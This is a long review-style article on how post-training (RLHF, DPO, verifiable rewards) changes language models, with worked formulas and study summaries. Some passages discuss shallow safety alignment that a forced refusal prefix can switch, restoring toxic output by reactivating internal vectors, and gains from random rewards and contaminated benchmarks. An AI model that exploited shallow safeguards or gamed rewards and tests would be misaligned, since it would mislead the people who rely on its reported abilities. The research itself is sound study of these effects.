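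Other teams have rewarded models for making themselves understood. Lennart Stöpler and colleagues (2025) had one model summarise a passage and a second model answer a question using only the summary, and they rewarded the first model if the answer was correct. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* that the reward changed how the first model wrote but didn't improve its scores on linguistic tests.

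In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), Xu, Ralston and colleagues paired a tiny model, which played the child, with Google's Gemini, which played the parent. Gemini rated the intelligibility of each of the child's replies in 25-turn conversations. The tiny model became more intelligible and more like real children, but its knowledge of syntax and word meaning didn't consistently improve.

Both results make sense if communication succeeds without good grammar. "Keys kitchen table" is a good answer to someone looking for their keys. Xu and colleagues even told Gemini that a badly formed utterance could count as intelligible. A reward for being understood discourages grammatical errors only when they cause confusion, and many of the errors in BLiMP would confuse nobody.

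Padovani and colleagues trained a model on 10 million words of dialogue between children and adults, then compared several ways of making its replies more appropriate. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The better reply was either what a child had said next or one generated by Meta's Llama model, and the worse one was a random utterance by another child. They also tried reinforcement learning with four rewards, such as similarity to Llama's answer or a rating from another large model.

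| Training after the dialogues | Picks the real reply over a random one | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| DPO on children's real replies | 68.4% | 64.8% | 55.6% |
| DPO on Llama's replies | 64.9% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, four rewards | 60.6–63.7% | 62.5–65.2% | 55.1–56.4% |

The model improved most clearly on new examples of exactly what it had trained on, and its grammar hardly changed. The poor results for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. Padovani and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study, they didn't search for the best training settings, and rewards sometimes collapsed partway through training.

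Feedback can still improve the skill it targets very efficiently. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a larger model rate a small model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. A model trained on 90 million words, followed by one million words of this interaction, scored higher than a model trained on 500 million words without feedback. The larger model both gave the feedback and did the scoring, which inflates the result. For the most extensively pretrained model, most grammar scores stayed the same, but it improved slightly at keeping track of objects through a passage, which is useful in a story.

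A model pretrained on only 20 million words barely improved with the same feedback, and its stories scored close to zero throughout. Reinforcement learning needs some good attempts to reinforce, and this model produced hardly any.

### Attempts followed by demonstrations

In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) tested feedback that begins at the start of training and includes a better answer. Their student model started with random parameters and had one interactive step after every three steps of ordinary text prediction. In the interactive step, the student completed a sentence from its first five tokens. A fully trained teacher model then completed the same sentence, and the student learned from both versions.

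The reward depended on the student's "age", measured in training steps:

reward = log(step at which such text normally appears / student's current step)

Text typical of a model at step 5,000 receives a reward of 2.3 if the student produces it at step 500, but −2.3 if the student produces it at step 50,000. Ma and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty to encourage the student to explore unfamiliar words.

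They counted a word as learned when the model had got halfway from its worst to its best predictions of that word. For common words in one set of texts, the averages correspond to these numbers of steps:

| Training | Steps to learn a common word |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | About 870 |
| With the student's attempts only | About 790 |
| With the teacher's demonstrations only | About 400 |
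| With both | About 125 |

Scores for the student's own attempts made little difference by themselves and slightly slowed learning on a second set of texts. But attempts helped a great deal when a demonstration followed. This resembles Saxton's finding that children learned "pold" better when they heard it just after saying "pelled". In both experiments, the learner gets a better version soon after producing its own.

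The advantage disappeared by the end of training, when students with and without a teacher had learned about the same number of words. It also depended on which words the teacher used. When Ma and colleagues removed 40 words from the demonstrations, the student learned those words no faster than a model with no teacher, and usually a little more slowly. Much of the benefit of interaction therefore came from additional, well-chosen examples, and interaction didn't make the student a better learner in general. Because the experiment measured word prediction, it leaves open whether the same method would help with grammar.

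### Did human feedback make GPT-3 more human?

In contrast to these modest results, Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues argue that human feedback changes a model's language substantially and makes it more like human language. They see this as evidence that children need interaction as well as exposure to examples.

In a comparison of the base model davinci with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 on the use of "is" and "are", only the RLHF model's accuracy tracked people's. The sentences varied in whether the subject and the second noun were singular or plural, and in whether a phrase ("The dog with the cats") or a clause ("The dog who ate the cakes") joined them. Like people, the RLHF model tended to make errors when a plural noun followed a singular subject.

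But the base model wasn't simply better at grammar, since it did worst on plural subjects followed by a clause, such as "The dogs who ate the cakes", where both nouns take "are". The RLHF model did best on all four types with plural subjects and worst on the two that combined a singular subject with a plural noun. A general bias towards "are" would produce much of that pattern even if the model didn't confuse the nouns as people do. A correlation also ignores overall accuracy, so it can be high even if the model makes far more mistakes than people do.

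The choice of models is a bigger problem. According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-003 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which had trained on a mixture of text and code. The two models therefore differed in their original training as well as in what came after. Base models are also worse at following instructions, so some of the gap may reflect how each model handled the prompt. OpenAI withdrew both models in January 2024, so nobody can rerun the comparison. Testing a family such as Tülu 3, whose developers published the model after each stage of training, would show which stage changes agreement.

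Even if RLHF was responsible, it isn't clear how. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that the base model had picked up agreement errors from its training text but rarely produced them, and that raters may have unconsciously favoured replies containing them. But if the errors were rare, raters would have seen few of them. They were also judging whole replies, so a wrong "are" would seldom have determined which one they preferred. It seems at least as likely that the errors were a side effect of training on something else.

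Experiments on people support their general claim better. In a 2024 study they cite by Felicity Frinsel, Fabio Trecca and Morten Christiansen, people learning an artificial language needed feedback to master complex patterns like the alternation between "gave the book to John" and "gave John the book". Hearing either that a response was right or that it was wrong helped them, and feedback still worked when the experimenters varied how often they gave it.

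## How preference training reweights a pretrained model

A base model gives some probability to every reply it could write, good or bad. RLHF shifts probability towards replies that score well, while the KL penalty penalizes shifts away from the base model. This trade-off has an exact solution, which helps explain how a modest amount of feedback can change a model's behaviour so much.

### Where reward and penalty balance

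For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the starting model's probability of writing reply x, p(x) the trained model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / p₀(x))

The sums run over all possible replies. To find the maximum, multiply each starting probability by exp(r(x)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

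p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Rearranging this gives r(x) = β ln(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β ln Z. Putting that expression into the objective in place of r(x) makes p₀ cancel out, which leaves

β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards, so training can't change it. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when p equals p*, so the best new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

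Suppose a model has only three possible replies, and β is 0.5.

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.14 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

Reply C has the highest reward and becomes 16 times as likely, but B is still more common because it started 29 times as likely as C. A model that always wrote C would score −0.3, a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.3. The untrained model scores 0.31, and the optimum scores 0.61. If β were 0.1, C would have 99.9% of the probability, and if β were 5, the three probabilities would hardly change.

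With no penalty, the optimum is to write C every time. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfectly accurate reward. They cite studies of translation, summarising and story-writing in which models trained only for reward became less fluent and more repetitive.

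Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes's rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. A learner who hears only short sentences, and concludes that long ones are probably not allowed, does the same kind of multiplication. For any two replies, Z cancels and leaves

new odds of B over A = old odds × exp((r(B) − r(A))/β)

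In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. So training multiplies the model's old odds by the rater's odds when β is 1, and by the square of the rater's odds when β is 0.5. Raters in the example favour B over A by 2.7 to 1, so with β at 0.5 the model's odds of producing B rather than A rise by a factor of 7.4.

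The comparison with Bayes has limits. Developers decide how strongly the evidence counts when they choose β, which a Bayesian can't do. The formula also takes the reward as given, including any mistakes in the reward model. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and say it offers little help with choosing settings such as β.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same result to give the reward r(x) as β ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) plus a constant. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore put the model's own probabilities into the formula and train directly on raters' choices.

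### Replies that start with almost no probability

A reply with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero however large its reward, because reweighting multiplies the reply's existing probability. Language models calculate each token's probability from an exponential, which is never exactly zero, so in principle a large enough reward can make any reply common.

A very unlikely reply may need an enormous reward to become common. If the example included a fourth reply, D, with a starting probability of one in a trillion, a reward of 2 would make D about 16 times as likely, which is still negligible. To reach a probability of one half, D would need a reward of about 14, and raters would have to prefer D to A more than a million times for every time they preferred A.

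Reinforcement learning acts only on what the model writes, so the model would also have to produce the reply during training. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each time, 31,000 attempts (one for each of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts) have about a 3% chance of including the reply. Mayer Martins and colleagues' least-trained storytelling model had this problem.

Any particular long reply is extremely improbable, however. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a 50% chance, the whole reply has a probability of about 1 in 10^60. The relevant quantity is the combined probability of all replies with some quality, such as politeness. Rewarding one polite reply also makes others more likely, because they all depend on the same parameters. Training can therefore progress in steps, as slightly better replies become common and make still better ones more likely. The formula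 describes the result training aims for, but it can't show whether training will achieve it.

### How much information feedback contains

A choice between two replies can carry at most one bit of information, and it usually carries less because raters disagree. According to Korbak and colleagues, InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, each rater must be right about 83% of the time. A single judgement then carries about 0.35 bits.

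A pass-or-fail result from an automatic check also carries at most one bit of information per attempt. If only one attempt in 100 passes, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the same.

Text carries far more information than evaluative feedback. A token the model gave a one-in-eight chance adds three bits, so a demonstration of 500 such tokens contains 1,500 bits. Much of that information may be useless. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the method. Over many attempts, rewards separate the useful features from the incidental ones, much as they separated good moves from blunders in Michie's matchbox machine.

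*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, used 5.93 trillion tokens. Even at one bit per token, that is about 740 gigabytes. A million human comparisons contain at most 125 kilobytes, roughly one six-millionth as much.

That count covers only the raters' choices. Preference training also exposes the model to the text of the replies, from which it learns little if it wrote them itself. If a stronger model wrote them, DPO raises the probability of that model's wording, so the comparison is partly a demonstration. Post-training as a whole also uses a lot of data. Olmo 3's developers used another 45 billion tokens for it.

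A small message can have a large effect if it selects among things the receiver already has. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one book among a million, though they couldn't convey what is in the book. A base model has learned from its training text how to write like a patient teacher, a lawyer or an angry teenager, and developers need very few bits to indicate which one they want.

Morris and colleagues took this to an extreme by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes), using a method that spread their effect across a model with more than seven billion parameters. They rewarded the model for correct answers to school maths problems, so the reward was verifiable rather than a human preference. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. When they trained 13 numbers on demonstrations instead, accuracy reached only 83%. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere quotes another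 team's figure of 88.2% for the same model before this training. The model had also already had some post-training. But most of its mathematical ability can't have come from the 26 bytes.

The amount of information in feedback limits how much new knowledge it can convey, but even one bit can tell someone something new, such as whether a treaty has passed. A learner can also work out a great deal from a short message, given enough time to compute.

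### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that training after pretraining mostly selects from what a model can already do. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and "alignment" then teaches it which style and format to use when it talks to people.

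If fine-tuning mostly selects among abilities a pretrained model already has, a few good examples should be enough to teach it to answer well. Zhou and colleagues trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without any preference feedback. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply to be at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time, and that of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

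These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of comparisons. LIMA was also less reliable on harmful requests, where style wasn't enough. Its training set contained 13 examples of how to handle them, and it responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. Still, just 1,000 examples produced a usable assistant that could hold a conversation, even though none of the examples was a dialogue.

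Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that models keep improving with more fine-tuning data. Performance followed a power law, so each doubling of the data had the same proportional effect. The pattern was more regular for mathematics, coding and multistep questions than for following instructions, where style presumably matters more.

Nathan Lambert more bluntly calls the hypothesis wrong in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert thinks the field learned in 2023 that post-training is for more than "vibes", and cites models' long chains of reasoning as a good current example. Yet Lambert also thinks the best simple account of post-training is elicitation, which means making a model reliably do what it could already do sometimes. So Lambert mainly objects to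 the word "format", and someone who counts a habit of reasoning at length as a format could accept both views.

### Measuring superficiality by program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to settle what the hypothesis means with a definition borrowed from the theory of computation. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

the length of the shortest program that can use the model and scores at least δ on the task

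The hypothesis then becomes that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many difficult tasks. The rest of what those tasks require must already be in the model.

A program can adapt the model by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning it on training examples stored in the program in compressed form, or by applying a stored set of adjustments to its parameters. The program's length doesn't include standard software libraries. Measuring program length puts earlier arguments on one scale, since a team that needed few examples and a team that changed few parameters had both found short programs.

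Before adaptation, none of the three base models tested got more than 30% of a set of school maths problems right. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The prompting script takes up 3,704 bits before any examples are added, so very little of a program this short can be information about French.

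The best scores needed longer programs. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its highest maths score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to reconcile their results with Raghavendra's. Good performance may take kilobytes of adaptation while the last few points take vastly more, so a steady improvement with more data doesn't show that the model learned much in making the first large gain.

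When the measurement was repeated, models that had been through post-training reached strong scores with programs of about a kilobyte, and longer programs added almost nothing. Post-training had apparently done most of the adapting already. This may be partly because the developers had included training material for both of the main tests.

The definition depends on the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute, so every figure is an upper bound. There is also no agreed threshold for calling a program short or a score high. The team couldn't measure how long a program would have to be without any model, so they couldn't say how much of the task the model contains.

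Another problem is that the measure counts a program's length but not its running time. A short program could set up a maths checker, have a model attempt millions of problems and train it on the successes. Even if the model discovered new methods this way, the change would still count as superficial under the definition, because the program was short. Low complexity means that little information came from outside, but the model may still have learned a lot.

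### Preferences and demonstrations

Most of this evidence concerns demonstrations. LIMA's training set contained nothing else, Raghavendra and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their short programs from worked examples. Demonstrations contain text the model might never have written, and the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty doesn't apply to them.

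In theory, neither fine-tuning nor best-of-N is always better. Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compared fine-tuning on good replies with best-of-N, in which an unchanged base model writes several replies and a reward model picks one. Fine-tuning learns more efficiently when the model can represent the desired behaviour exactly, particularly for long replies. When it can't, best-of-N can do better.

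To separate the effects of the training stages, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested several models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Their performance was measured by d′, which is zero for guessing and negative when the answers lean the wrong way. On summaries of textbook chapters, OLMo 2 scored −0.12 as a base model and −0.50 after training on demonstrations. It stayed close to that after preference training (−0.46) and reinforcement learning (−0.44). Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after training on demonstrations and also changed little afterwards.

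One exception was a version of OLMo 3 that, on short chat messages, got worse only at the preference stage. Nobody had asked raters to reward good judgements about authorship, so these results concern a side effect of preference training. Preference training would also be expected to change the model less than training on demonstrations does, because the KL penalty normally keeps the model close to the version that has already learned from demonstrations.

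Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. The probes could distinguish the human texts from the AI ones even though the models' answers did not, so the models already had the information. Post-training can also help a model use such information in its answers. Several base models answered badly when asked whether negated statements were true, although probes could detect the truth almost perfectly, and post-training largely corrected their answers.

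In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. Each label was either "human" or "AI", so together they contained at most 250 bytes of information. This small amount of feedback redirected the model's existing knowledge, improving its judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but making its answers on chat messages systematically wrong. The labels had taught it to rely on features that distinguish human from AI writing in news, and those features apparently indicate the opposite in chats.

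A change in how a model uses its knowledge may begin before the layers where it is largest, because small early changes can grow as they pass through the network. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which studied only demonstrations, found that the final layers change most. But Laubrock made hybrids from two copies of Apertus, one from before the demonstrations and one from after. Replacing the first eight of the base model's 32 layers with the fine-tuned ones was enough to ruin its judgements of the textbook summaries.

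### What preference training leaves inside the model

In an early study of preference training, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less abusive. They first located the parts of the network that promote insults and swearing. Each layer contains thousands of units that each add a fixed vector to the model's internal state when active, and some of these vectors make abusive words more likely.

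Training converged after about 6,000 pairs of replies, whose labels total no more than 750 bytes. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors, like every other parameter, barely changed. Many tiny adjustments had together shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those vectors less. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxic output back by reactivating them.

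That explanation now looks too simple. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the role of the toxic units by setting only their activity to its post-DPO level, which produced only part of the reduction in toxicity. The study traced the rest to four groups of units spread throughout the network, including many with no obvious connection to abuse. It still supports the broader point, because editing the activity of these four groups in the model before DPO lowered toxicity even more than DPO did.

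Small shifts can be enough because the difference in log-probability between two possible next tokens is a linear function of the model's final internal state. Moving that state a fixed distance in one direction therefore multiplies the odds between the two tokens by a constant, just as a reward does in the formula for the optimum. *MetaSteer* (2026) treats DPO as roughly this kind of fixed shift, though the approximation holds only for small changes.

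Preference training may also alter how a model evaluates its options. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal state that seems to reflect whether the model is on the right track. The study used DPO to train 50 copies of a model, each to prefer a particular word. After training, the preferred word ranked highest along this direction more often in 44 of the copies, and the average increase across all 50 was 15 percentage points. But artificially strengthening the direction for a word in the prompt didn't make the model choose that word, so the direction may reflect the preference without causing it.

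*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from 2023 and 2024 with versions that had learned to refuse harmful requests through demonstrations and preference training. On harmful answers, the two versions differed mostly in the probabilities of the first few tokens. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of the test requests. Forcing its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2%, because the base model could already continue a refusal once it had begun.

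Something like this follows from the formula. If all replies with the same harmful opening get the same low reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number. The opening becomes rarer, but once it has occurred, each continuation is exactly as likely as it was before training. A higher reward for replies that start this way and then refuse would change that. But a model that nearly always refuses at once rarely writes the harmful opening, so it has few chances to earn that reward, as Qi and colleagues also note.

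Newer training methods have more effect on the later parts of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that proceeds in stages, and measured how much each reduced the probability of unsafe text at every position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version's average effect was 2.7 times as large. Only some preference training methods, therefore, confine their changes to the opening words.

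The choice of method also affects what happens inside the network. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three small models that had already been post-trained, then tested how easily a probe could tell preferred replies from rejected ones. PPO, the algorithm typically used for RLHF, left the replies about as easy to separate as before. KTO and GRPO made them easier to separate, while DPO made them harder in two of the three models.

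These internal differences hardly showed in conversation. On a standard test scored out of ten, all four methods left each model within about 0.15 points of its starting score. Two models can therefore behave almost identically after preference training that changed them in quite different ways. Only a method called ORPO did obvious damage, lowering one model's score from 6.3 to 2.1.

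## Whether reward can teach a model something new

Preference training mostly changes which replies a model chooses from those it could already write. Verifiable rewards might do more, because an automatic check can score millions of attempts. If a model happens to try a good method, training could make it use that method often. Programs that learned Go and Atari games by trial and error found strategies that nobody had shown them. Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether language models also find new strategies or only become more reliable at what they could already do.

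### Reliability and reach

A model's accuracy on a single attempt rises if it learns to solve new problems, but also if it becomes more consistent on problems it used to solve occasionally. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, helps to separate the two. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

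| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's average pass@k | Trained model's average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as reliable, but it can solve only one of the problems. If each model gets seven or more attempts, the base model does better.

Pass@k at a large k measures whether a model can solve a problem within many attempts, even if it rarely succeeds on any one of them. But it is informative only if k is small enough to be practical, because with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct solution.

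### The case that reward only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

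Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. The team therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

It isn't clear why training narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. The trained models' answers were less varied than the base model's, but making them equally random recovered only a little of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

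A model that learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Worked solutions can contain methods that the learner would never have tried.

### Random rewards

Some gains don't seem to require any information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

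*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping. To keep each step small, the training algorithm stops pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved too far, typically 20% above or below its old value. A token that starts at 90% can fall below its lower limit of 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which it can't reach. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of common tokens but no increases, so even random rewards can strengthen a model's habits.

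This model often reasons by writing computer code, and its answers tend to be correct more often when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to over 90%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes two rival explanations for why random rewards can improve a model's scores. The first is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and on a benchmark free of leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second is that random rewards help strong models generally, since clipping is too weak to carry a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also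 improved. But in the original study, Llama and OLMo 2 gained little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. The review leaves the question open.

The scores before training may also have understated the models' ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards but concluded that the prompt format had probably lowered the untrained model's score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt with irrelevant text raised the same model's score by 19.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to outscore the untrained model with a better prompt.

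Correct rewards added almost eight more points on MATH-500 than random ones, and they worked on the clean benchmark, so the random-reward results don't show that correct rewards teach nothing. But a large rise in a score is weak evidence of learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this by rewarding models by coin toss to measure what they can already reach.

### Problems that training "fixed"

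Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a small model on school maths problems before and after reinforcement learning, having it always choose the most probable next token. They found 29 problems that it got wrong before and right afterwards. When they gave the model from before reinforcement learning 64 attempts at each of these problems, it solved all 29.

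The untrained model already solved these problems on 23.5% of attempts on average, so a "fixed" problem may be one the model could sometimes solve before training. This result provides little evidence about hard problems.

In another model, much of the early improvement was in formatting. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% when only correct answers inside the required tags counted, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when correct answers in any format counted. A much longer run raised accuracy in any format to 40.8%, so training eventually improved the answers as well as their formatting.

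Du and colleagues also put a few worked examples in the prompt. On the school maths problems, this raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% it reached with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, which is harder, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. That larger gain is still compatible with sharpening, because it was measured on single attempts.

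### The case that reward expands what a model can do

A model that can look things up may benefit from rewards in a way that a model answering from memory cannot. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured this with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use a tool up to T times. For example, a model asked for the nationality of a film's director must find out who the director is before it can search for the nationality. If it knows neither fact already, it will fail when limited to one search per attempt, however many attempts it gets.

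The team trained one copy of a model with rewards for correct answers and another on demonstrations of expert searches, using the same 200 problems. They then gave each model 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
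| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The main evidence for expansion is the small rise from 77 to 81. After reinforcement learning, the model gained five problems and lost one. If training had no effect, and each of those six problems was equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five. The maths row also shows how much the counts can change without relevant training. Neither copy had practised maths, yet one gained three problems and lost three, and the other improved by five.

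The evidence for a gap between the two kinds of training is stronger. On the dependent searches, the rewarded copy solved nine problems that the imitating copy never did, while the imitating copy solved only one that the rewarded copy never did. A split like that would happen by chance about one time in 50.

Oddly, imitation reduced the model's reach here but expanded it for Yue and colleagues, perhaps because the demonstrations came from different sources. Yue's model learned from a stronger model's long chains of reasoning, whereas Zhai and colleagues built their demonstrations from notes on which paragraphs supported each answer.

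Zhai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and that the improvement came from how the model combined what it found. So even in this study, reinforcement learning seems to have expanded the model's abilities by reweighting its existing strategies.

*KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on training models to search large document collections, found a bigger difference. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the best of two answers by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the untrained one. For a second model, the team removed from the training data the questions that the untrained version had failed on all 16 attempts. After training, the model solved 37.2% of those questions at least some of the time. Some of that gain probably didn't come from training, because the untrained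 model would also have solved some of the questions if given another 16 attempts.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that sharpening comes from the usual order of training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. Reinforcement learning raised the school maths accuracy of a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%, and it also raised pass@32. When they trained a copy on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

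Bansal and colleagues conclude that imitation limits exploration. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues trained their maths models with rewards straight after pretraining, with no imitation stage in between, and those models still solved fewer problems than their base models when both were allowed many attempts. Bansal and colleagues measured only up to 32 attempts, and in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons the base model overtook the trained one later than that. Bansal and colleagues' reported gains also leave out some runs that started from the earliest copies of the model and failed to improve.

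The studies differ greatly in how many attempts they gave the untrained model to solve each problem. Suppose the model solves a problem once in every 200 attempts, on average.

| Study | Largest k | Chance that k attempts all fail on that problem |
|---|---|---|
| KARL | 16 | 92% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 32 | 85% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 64 | 73% |
| Du and colleagues | 64 | 73% |
| Yue and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.6% |

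All three studies that report expansion stopped at 64 attempts or fewer. More attempts might not reverse their results, since the gap in Zhai and colleagues' study was still widening at 64. But with so few attempts, the problems that the base model seems unable to solve are often ones it solves rarely.

### A locked chest

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model learned from its training text, or what an ideal learner would do next. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by building a small world and training models only on that world.

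In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failure always gives the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or the lock has changed. Other obstacles work the same way with other tools, and the team tested nine such rules.

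Bayes's rule gives the probability that the lock has changed after k failures with the key:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one try is left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

The models learned from 9 million games by a scripted player that switched with exactly these probabilities, so the team knew each model's prior. The models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving the room in time, changed these figures to 10% and 77%, so the models made the better choice more often in both cases.

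Next, the team made early switching rare in the training games. When the scripted players switched after two failures in one of every 23 decisions, most runs of reinforcement learning with small groups of attempts learned to switch. None of 90 runs learned it when the rate was at most one in 232. The key usually worked, so using it kept earning rewards, and the models became even less likely to try the hammer. In these runs, reward only sharpened the models' existing tendencies, as Yue and colleagues describe.

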